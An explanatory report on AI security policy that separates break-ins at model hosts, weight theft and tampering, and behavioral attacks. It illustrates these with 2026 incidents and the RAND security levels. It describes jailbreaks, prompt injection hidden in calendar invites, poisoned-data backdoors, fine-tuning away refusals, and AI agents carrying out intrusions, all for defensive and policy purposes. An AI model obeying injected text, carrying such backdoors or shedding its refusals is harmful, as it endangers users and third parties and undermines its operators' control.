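# Infrastructure attacks, weight tampering and behavioral exploits: how AI security policy confuses them

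## The parts of an AI system and the ways each can be attacked

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to attack or misuse them. A chatbot has a trained model, the computers and software that run it, the filters around it, and often tools for searching the web or sending email. Attackers have found ways into all of these parts. Some steal passwords, some plant text on websites in the hope that a developer will train a model on it, and many use only an ordinary account and cleverly phrased questions. Public debate tends to use one name for all of these attacks, so lawmakers and companies risk responding to cleverly phrased questions with measures designed to prevent theft.

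### The path of a single request

The model itself is a large collection of numbers called weights. As Rescorla (2026) describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the user's text enters a first layer of weights, the output passes through the next layer, and so on until a reply comes out. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, a much cheaper stage, it learns from chosen examples how to hold a conversation and which requests to refuse. Refusal behavior is therefore stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can remove it.

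When a customer asks a commercial chatbot to arrange a meeting with two colleagues, the request first reaches the provider's account system, which ties it to a login or an access key. This lets the provider limit each customer's usage, look for suspicious patterns, and block a customer.

The next part is the serving software, which loads the weights onto a computer, passes text to them and returns the result. It usually puts the operator's standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of the user's words. Ollama is a popular choice for people who run models on their own machines. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) separates Ollama's commands for managing models (download, copy, create, delete) from those for using them (send a prompt, get an answer), and treats each group as a separate route of attack. Ollama requires no password by default, so a stranger who finds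 an exposed installation can run both kinds of command. A search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 exposed installations.

To learn what strangers do with such access, Elzer and colleagues put four decoy servers on the internet for 84 days in the summer of 2026. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated scans, but some senders tried to interfere with the installed models or plant cryptocurrency-mining software on the host, and others wrote prompts meant to extract information or override instructions. The decoys ran no real model, so the study could record attempts but not whether they would have succeeded.

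Many providers also place filters around the weights, often classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check text for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to the company's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for subjects such as cyberattack techniques and virology. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing objectionable. A blocked request may go to a less capable Claude model instead.

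If the request for a meeting passes, it reaches the weights, which first output a specially formatted line requesting a calendar lookup. A surrounding program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, recognises the line, performs the lookup and feeds the result back to the model without notifying the customer. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The model never accesses the calendar directly, but everything the lookup returns, including any text an outsider wrote into an invitation, enters the model in the same stream as the customer's own words.

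The provider or an approved cloud company runs nearly all of the system when a model is closed. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and whoever runs a copy decides how to set up the rest of the system.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it: closed model | Who controls it: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Identifies the person asking; allows limits and bans | Provider | Whoever runs the copy; a private copy needs no accounts |
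| Serving software | Loads the weights, adds the system prompt, passes text in and out | Provider or approved cloud | Whoever runs the copy |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Provider | Whoever runs the copy, who can leave them out |
| Weights | Turn input into output; hold the refusal training | Provider | Everyone who has downloaded them |
| Tools | Look things up and act on other systems | Provider, customer or both | Whoever runs the copy |

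The table shows two levels of access to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. At one of the middle levels, customers can fine-tune a closed model through the provider's interface without holding the weights. A company can also host an open-weight model behind a login, and its customers then depend on that company's filters much as they would with a closed model. When something goes wrong, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone adopt one.

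Filters can also change while the weights stay the same, so what a user can get from a model depends on components outside it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that the company released in June 2026 on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive security work.

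### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI the three categories that information security has long used to sort damage: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An AI system's secrets include its weights, its training data and what its users type, and the theft of weights is the clearest breach. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the machines it runs on. A backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, violates integrity. Availability means that the service works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre with traffic.

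Among attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because a sabotaged model does worse on performance tests, while a subverted model may score as well as before.

An investigator who knows whether a victim lost confidentiality, integrity or availability still does not know how the attacker caused the loss. A developer can lose secrets because a thief copied the weights from a server, or because a rival sent the model many questions and trained its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its guardrails forbid, does not fit these categories well. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon has not stolen the provider's secrets, altered its files or interrupted its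 service.

### Three attack surfaces and four questions

An attack surface is a part of a system through which an attacker can act on it. Three are useful to distinguish for policy.

*Hosting infrastructure* is the servers, cloud accounts, software, credentials and staff access a company uses to store, train and serve a model. Attacks on it are familiar computer break-ins and require no knowledge of machine learning.

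*Weights and supply chain* covers the model itself and the outside material that goes into it, such as training data, downloaded model files and software packages. The typical attack is weight tampering, which is an unauthorised change, made directly or through training, to a model that other people rely on. The attacker may never access the victim's servers.

*Behavior* is what the model does with its input. Jailbreaks are attacks on behavior. So is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it works against its own user. Safeguard removal, which means retraining or editing a copy of the model until it no longer refuses, also belongs here. Although it alters weights, the person doing it changes only their own copy, and the effect is to remove safeguards, as in a jailbreak.

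Four questions sort most incidents:

1. What access did the attacker need?
2. What did the attacker change or take?
3. Who suffered the harm?
4. What repair would close the hole?

Asking who was harmed matters more with AI than with most software. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw in a normal program endangers the people who run it. They have a reason to install the patch, and each installation leaves attackers one fewer target. The victims of a jailbreak may never have used the model. Someone who wants the model's help with a weapon has no reason to install an update, and the victims are no safer even if every honest user installs it.

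None of the questions is about what the system did in the end. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-driven robots, sets out the same rule. A robot's wrong action is a consequence of the attack, and the analyst should classify the attack by where it enters the system, which might be a typed instruction, a doctored image in front of the camera or false data about the robot's state.

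### One chatbot, four causes

Suppose a university runs a chatbot for its students on its own servers, using an open-weight model. A screenshot circulates in which the chatbot explains, step by step, how to make a toxic gas.

An intruder may have obtained an administrator's password, rewritten the system prompt and switched off the output filter. The weights are unchanged, so retraining the model would not help. The attack harms the university, its students and anyone the gas reaches. Staff have to cancel the password, find out how it leaked, restore the settings from a clean copy and check what else the intruder accessed or changed.

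If the settings are in order and the recipe appears only when a message contains a certain odd phrase, somebody has put a backdoor in the weights, and they didn't need access to the university to do it. Zingg and colleagues describe two ways an outsider can do this. They can post poisoned text on sites from which developers collect training data, or offer a doctored copy of a well-known model on a page that looks like the real one. Changing passwords doesn't help in either case. If the university downloaded a fake, staff can detect it by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original's, and then replace the file. If the poison went in during the developer's own training, the hashes match and every other user of the model has the same backdoor. Light retraining doesn't reliably remove the backdoor and sometimes only hides it better. To be certain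 it is gone, the developer would have to train the model again from scratch.

A simpler explanation is a jailbreak. A student with a normal login presented the request as a scene in a novel, a trick that Rescorla illustrates with a phishing email. Nothing in the system has changed, and the people at risk are those who might breathe the gas. The university can suspend the student and add a filter that recognises the trick. Since every request passes through its servers, the filter covers all users at once. After researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic similarly trained a new classifier to block the technique, though this also meant flagging more harmless coding requests. The company concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so this kind of repair blocks one technique and leaves others to be found.

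In the last case, someone downloaded the same model, used some computing power to retrain the copy until it stopped refusing, and ran it at home under the chatbot's name, so the conversation never went through the university's servers. The answer to the fourth question is uncomfortable here, because neither the university nor the developer can reach the copy. Releasing a better version does not help if the copy's owner declines to install it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must test the model before release and assume that adversaries will tamper with it. For chemical weapons, Rescorla looks to measures outside the model, such as restricting precursor materials and detecting attempts to buy them.

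The screenshot looks the same in all four cases. The university's staff would need the record of changes to the settings, the fingerprint of the model file and the chat logs to tell them apart. For example, if the logs were intact but didn't include the conversation, that would suggest it took place on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

### Other ways to divide the field

Rescorla classifies attacks by who is malicious: a user who wants forbidden output, a provider who misuses customers' data or returns false answers, or an outsider whose data reaches the model during training or use. This helps expose questions of trust, especially how little the customer of a hosted model can check. It is less useful for telling repairs apart, because it groups poisoned training data and injected prompts together as malicious outside data, though only the poisoned data has a lasting effect on the weights.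 Rescorla also mostly sets ordinary break-ins aside as not specific to AI. The four adversaries of Zingg and colleagues (someone acting through the model's inputs, an outside poisoner, a malicious insider and a malicious developer) likewise leave no obvious place for an outsider who breaks in. Omitting break-ins is reasonable in work about models, but they are one of the things people confuse in policy debates.

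A more common division is between safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. AI safety is about avoiding unintended harm, and AI security is about withstanding deliberate attack. They compare this to protecting a message in transit. A checksum, a number computed from the text, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary who alters the message can compute a new one. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, also separates attacks from failures, on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines.

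In practice, people use "safety" and "security" less consistently than the definitions suggest. Lin and colleagues note that the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, counted malicious use as a safety issue. Anthropic's "safety classifiers" exist largely to stop deliberate misuse. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as protecting the system from unauthorised use, disruption and tampering, and safety as the system behaving ethically, reliably and in line with human values. A jailbreak that yields a weapon recipe can therefore be classed as a safety or a security problem, depending on the document. Even when everyone agrees that an incident is a security problem, the label doesn't help in choosing a fix, because it covers the stolen password, the poisoned file and the jailbreak alike.

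Chang and colleagues also divide attacks by stage of the model's life. Data poisoning happens during training and prompt injection after deployment, and a defence that works at one stage may be irrelevant at another. This division is more useful for deciding what to repair, but a stolen administrator's password can do damage at any stage.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use a more abstract scheme that classifies attacks by their direction between data and models. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks fall into a single class because in each of them data acts on a model. The grouping is natural for someone studying the mathematics, but it puts three of the university's four cases together. Wang and Luan are interested in how one attack can make another easier. Poisoning a model, for instance, can make it easier to find out whether a given record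 was in its training data. Intruders also combine surfaces in practice, and an investigator then has to ask the four questions again for each step of the attack.

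## Break-ins at the companies that host models

Many organisations that use AI never run a model themselves. They send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented servers and charges for the answers. Someone who breaks into those servers can read the requests, use the processors or copy the customers' access keys.

### From one login to the whole system

Sometimes intruders get in through a server that its owner left on the open internet without a password, like the Ollama installations that Elzer and colleagues counted. Sometimes they exploit a software flaw that lets them run commands. Often they log in with a working credential, such as a password or an access key.

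An intruder's first login rarely gives access to anything valuable, so the intruder looks for a second credential that gives more access. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, traced one such intrusion for the cloud security company Wiz. The attacker began with stolen login details for the service where the victim kept its source code. The victim had given its build system, which automatically tests and publishes new code, standing permission to act in its cloud account. The attacker added branches to the code that made the build system collect the passwords and keys it could access, and then copied out both the credentials and the code.

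Meanwhile, the attacker stole a token, the machine equivalent of a login, from one of the victim's applications. The token had permission to start new programs that could read the whole disk of the underlying machine. The attacker started one and collected every other token on that machine. One of these, which belonged to a utility that manages security certificates, could also read the secrets of the victim's deployment tool. Those secrets gave the attacker control of the entire cluster of machines.

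This route does not depend on whether the victim runs AI. The operator used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. McCarthy and Ramati tied the same operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The agents were conspicuous, labelling their own accounts and programs "pentest" (short for penetration test), but they changed internet address for almost every request, using more than 220 addresses against a single target, so blocking addresses did little good. Wiz's ordinary detection rules, which don't distinguish between human and AI attackers, picked up the activity.

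### What an AI host has that a thief wants

The software that serves models is young. *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from Tencent (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), points out that established vulnerability databases lack entries for much of it. Even where an entry exists, a scanner has to work out whether the installed version is affected, and some projects number their releases in ways that scanners cannot compare. The serving program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, which can make a scanner stop with an error or silently misjudge the version. Individuals and small teams with little security expertise run many of these programs and often connect them directly to the internet. The resulting risks are mundane. Strangers can use expensive processors without logging in, or find the owner's keys in a configuration file.

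An AI host holds text that customers might not put anywhere else, such as draft contracts and passwords pasted into a chat. Platforms for AI developers store their customers' keys to other AI services, so one break-in can give an attacker the keys to many companies' accounts.

Providers bill usage to the account linked to an access key, so anyone who holds the key can run up charges on that account. Investigators call the theft and resale of this access LLMjacking, after "large language model", and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets in the credentials. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it. Google's investigators saw more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers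 stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, also written for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) followed two stolen keys that they could trace to a vendor breach. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. The test was a request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one to Opus 5.5, which worked. Over the following days, each key was used for between 14 and 120 requests a day, with the two used about a minute apart. This looks like a program checking that the keys were still valid.

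Four days after the test, the attacker tried one of the keys on a long list of models from different makers, then began sending bulk traffic a few hours later. In thirty hours the attacker made about 800,000 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and about 90% of them succeeded. The key's permissions allowed requests to go to data centres around the world, which spread the load, so usage limits held back only about 6% of calls.

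Nobody had altered the models, and they answered as they would have answered the paying customer. Stricter guardrails might have limited what buyers of the access could use the models for, but would not have stopped the theft. Replacing the key during the four quiet days would have avoided nearly all the cost.

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. The companies reported that attackers searched for stored keys, especially keys to AI services, but no single flaw connects the incidents. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their breaches to credentials, Railway to its build systems, Warp to an outside vendor and OpenCode to an old system. Individual OpenCode users faced bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach. OpenCode and CommandCode say the thieves wanted model outputs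 for distillation. If so, they stole the keys to carry out a different kind of attack. By November 23, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty more related disclosures.

SecurityWeek reported that a similar breach happened before October at Braintrust, which also stored customers' keys to AI providers. It affected one customer, and three more noticed suspicious spikes in usage. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, disclosed a break-in in July 2026 and found no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

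### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered an outsider using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), citing the company's bulletins, reports that the intruder read the environment variables of some customers' evaluation jobs. These are settings that a program loads when it starts, and customers had stored access keys in them. Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

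The second breach came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The cloud company had a security incident on October 23. The next day an attacker used that company to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved.

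At first Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. On November 9, after outside investigators had examined its systems, it reported that intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The Bloomberg report connects the access to the weights to the first breach, while *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) connects it to the second. Access to weights raises the question of theft, but Fireworks has not reported that anyone changed a model. Guardrails would have made no difference, because the intruders got the material from storage and settings rather than by prompting a model.

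Notion, which makes software for shared documents and notes, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort users' AI chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. The intruders got chat transcripts from the sorting work. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the theft affected fewer than 1% of customer workspaces, and for the vast majority of those the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. Cornelißen objects that a missing label is little comfort to someone whose chat contains a client's name or a password. Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat, and Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that the exposed data included third-party access keys.

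Notion found out about this slowly, which delayed its notice to customers. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. Fireworks did not warn Notion that real customer data might be involved until November 6. Notion wrote to the affected customers on November 9, sixteen days after the second breach.

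Two other companies trace incidents to Fireworks, though David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. On October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud storage area Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained further credentials, which an attacker used to put a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache, where users could download it for about eleven hours. That last step was a supply-chain attack on ordinary software. It did not affect Claude's weights, and stopping it required removing the extension and cancelling the credentials.

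### Prompts stolen on arrival

The companies in October found their own break-ins or heard about them from a supplier, but three inference providers learned of theirs only when Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Dragos researchers planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November, then waited to see whether anyone used them. Each planted secret appeared in only one place, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. The researchers concluded that attackers had been stealing data inside all three providers, in one case since mid-July.

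In the largest case, the researchers sent a couple of hundred Amazon cloud keys, each in a single request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. A model's guardrails cannot protect a request that never reaches the model. The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts they opened for files and more secrets, and tried to create new keys for Bedrock, perhaps to use or resell the AI access.

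Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention, which is supposed to mean the host never stores the prompt. HD Moore, the chief research officer at Dragos, wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder can copy the prompt as it arrives, whether or not the host stores it.

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to outside providers. On November 22 it announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to) and notified all customers who might be affected. It reported no breach of its own systems. These steps protect later requests but cannot retrieve copies already taken. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly took real customers' prompts too, since the providers handled them alongside the bait.

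Dragos also found prompts leaking without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI access offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected whatever customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Patches and stronger passwords would not prevent this, because the recipient of the prompt is the one misusing it.

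One marketplace seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to every prompt. This is the only practice in this episode that could change a model's behavior. The weights stay the same, but the model answers a prompt that the customer only partly wrote.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents went in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the systems as sales, human resources and IT. The exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal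 system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, the programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

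On both accounts, Claude's weights and behavior stayed the same, and making Claude refuse more requests would not have protected the salary records. It is harder to judge how close the researchers came to anything more dangerous, because Anthropic is the only public source on where the access ended. Anthropic may keep its weights well separated from its sales software, or Cathedral may have stopped once it had enough for a report.

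### Conventional defences

Security staff already know the defences. Servers should require a login before doing anything, and operators should install security updates promptly. Software can check much of this automatically. The Tencent team's scanner has more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components. A fixed rule can find a known flaw quickly and with few false alarms when the flaw leaves a clear trace. Yang and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaks, for which nobody can write a fixed rule, so testers have to try many attacks and judge the answers. A good result on one kind of test is therefore not evidence of a good result on the other.

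Because some intruders will get in anyway, the next defence is to limit what they can reach. The certificate utility in the Wiz case had no obvious need to read the deployment tool's secrets, and without that permission the attacker would have had to find another route to the cluster. Separating networks limits access between whole groups of machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that after its breaches Fireworks revoked credentials, cut back excessive permissions, isolated affected systems and restricted the paths between networks. The company also suspended customers' self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for some jobs, so these measures can inconvenience customers.

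Credential rotation, the regular replacement of keys, shortens the time a stolen key can be used. It is most effective against thieves who wait, like the one with the Bedrock key, and works poorly against those who act within hours, like the one in the Dragos study. A spending limit or a rule that the key works only from the owner's network is more useful against thieves who act quickly.

Short data retention reduces what an intruder finds in storage. If nobody had kept the Notion transcripts at Fireworks, the intruders could not have taken them from there. Short retention does not protect requests that a thief copies as they arrive, so a provider has to protect its entry point as well.

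### What a customer can check

Customers can seldom tell whether a host does any of this, because they see the answers it returns but not what it stores. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would retain no data. Cornelißen quotes Notion as saying it learned during the investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says that its inference service keeps no data by default and that the breaches did not affect it. Its update does not mention Notion, so the two statements remain unreconciled. Cornelißen argues that a contractual promise of zero retention does not technically prevent a host from keeping data.

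A zero-retention promise can also be narrower than it sounds. Notion's commitment to its enterprise customers covers requests to model providers, but not functions such as chat history and Insights, which need stored data. An administrator who switched on Insights would have had to read the help pages closely to notice this exception.

The chain of companies can also be long. A Notion customer's chat went to Notion and then to Fireworks, which kept some of its machines with another cloud company. In the Dragos study, one router forwarded part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Even an honest answer from a host may be wrong, since three of them did not know that intruders were in their systems.

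Bait like Dragos's is one of the few tests that a customer can run from outside. Use of a planted key shows that somebody has read the prompt, but the test can't detect a thief who collects prompts without using the key. David advises customers to assume that a vendor may fail, and to give it keys that open as little as possible and work only from known networks, send it the minimum of data, keep a record of where secrets are, and practise cutting it off quickly. Uber cut its connections on October 9, the day the provider notified it, but the attacker had been reading its data two days earlier.

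## Theft and unauthorised use of models

The intruders in the October breaches mostly took customers' data and access keys. Some attackers want the model itself, and people use "stealing the model" for at least three different acts. A thief can copy the weights, someone can use a restricted model without permission while its weights stay on the provider's servers, or a competitor can distil the model using only its answers.

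| Act | What the attacker ends up holding | Can the developer cut it off? | Do the guardrails survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The complete model, to run anywhere | No | The filters stay behind, and the thief can retrain the copy until it stops refusing |
| Unauthorised use | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, once someone notices | Yes |
| Distillation | A new model that imitates some of the original's abilities | It can close the accounts, but cannot recall the answers or the new model | On the original, yes; the new model has whatever its maker gives it |

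The differences between stealing a model and using it without authorisation matter most once the developer finds out. The developer can cancel an unauthorised user's access to its servers the same day, but it cannot cut off access to a stolen copy of the model.

### What a copy is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies a model's weights avoids that expense, but still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many engineers have to know it, and one of them could memorise and leak it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

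A stolen copy of a model runs without the provider's accounts and filters. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the remaining safeguards from them.

Large model weights are harder to steal. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes, and a thief inside the data centre has to send all of them out over the network unnoticed. If the connection were limited to one megabyte per second, sending two terabytes would take 23 days. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size first would cut that to a little over two days.

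*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compressing a model's weights could make them quicker to steal, and considers three possible defences within the model. A developer could make the weights harder to compress, keep changing them to hinder a slow theft, or watermark them, which helps only after a theft, by letting investigators recognise the stolen copy. How feasible such thefts are in practice remains uncertain.

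### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. They then estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against one of these classes, and includes all the measures from the levels below.

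| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
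| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that caps how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL4 hardware, rather than software, has to enforce the most important protections, because a state may know of unpublished software flaws. RAND also recommends confidential computing at this level, in which the processor protects the weights even while using them. At SL5 the developer would isolate every copy of the weights except those in production use. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and expected that reaching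 it would require help from the national security community.

The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the bottom of the scale than about the top. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some considered capping the output rate extremely useful, while others thought it both ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. Some also insisted on cutting access to the weights to the low tens of people, but others saw no need.

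Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. If a developer guards its main servers closely but a researcher has left a copy of the model on a less secure machine, a thief can take that copy.

### Secrecy and integrity

All five levels are about keeping weights secret. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and excluded integrity, so it left data poisoning off its list of attacks.

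A model can be stolen without being tampered with, and vice versa. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so customers get the same answers as before, while a saboteur can alter a model without taking anything. Capping outgoing data slows the thief but not the saboteur, whose change may be small and goes into the system. Some precautions, such as limiting who can reach the weights, help against both. SL3 also includes frequent comparisons of a system's configuration with a trusted baseline, which can reveal unauthorised changes. Still, a policymaker who learns that a company has reached SL4 knows how hard its weights are to steal, but not whether its training data was clean.

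For open-weight models, only integrity is left to protect. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download, but the people who download it still need to know that their copy is genuine.

### How far developers have got

Most leading developers have promised to protect their models' weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists weight security as a shared element. These promises can be conditional, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The evaluation gave that policy zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained none. RAND expects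 some of the strongest measures to take years, so a developer that waits for such evidence may have a dangerous model well before it can protect it.

Outsiders can only estimate how well companies secure their models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at SL2 or SL3 and suggested that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes security among developers as uneven. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies have not matched their security to the most advanced models they use internally. Those models are presumably more attractive to thieves than models already on sale.

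In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first revision of a standard for the highest security level, aimed at AI data centres. Companies can now build towards this standard, but its publication is not evidence that any of them meets it.

Gekker and colleagues consider protecting weights from the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for the field. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose.

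### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The break-ins that made news in 2026 mostly involved other material. In September a seller offered code from the French developer Mistral. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked much like code leaked in May and that the company denied a new intrusion. The same month, security testers from Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Source code is valuable to a competitor, who would still need the data and computing power to produce the weights.

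Intruders at Fireworks AI, a hosting company, accessed incomplete model weights belonging to its customers. Nobody has reported that these included a leading developer's closed model.

RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These older cases belong on a list of thefts only if the list includes leaks.

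The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the owner of a copied file still has it and may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws in testing and written working exploits for them. The company withheld it from general release because of these abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to a dozen named partners and about 40 other organisations for defensive work.

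A small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Someone employed at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group took clues from an earlier leak of data from Mercor, an AI training startup.

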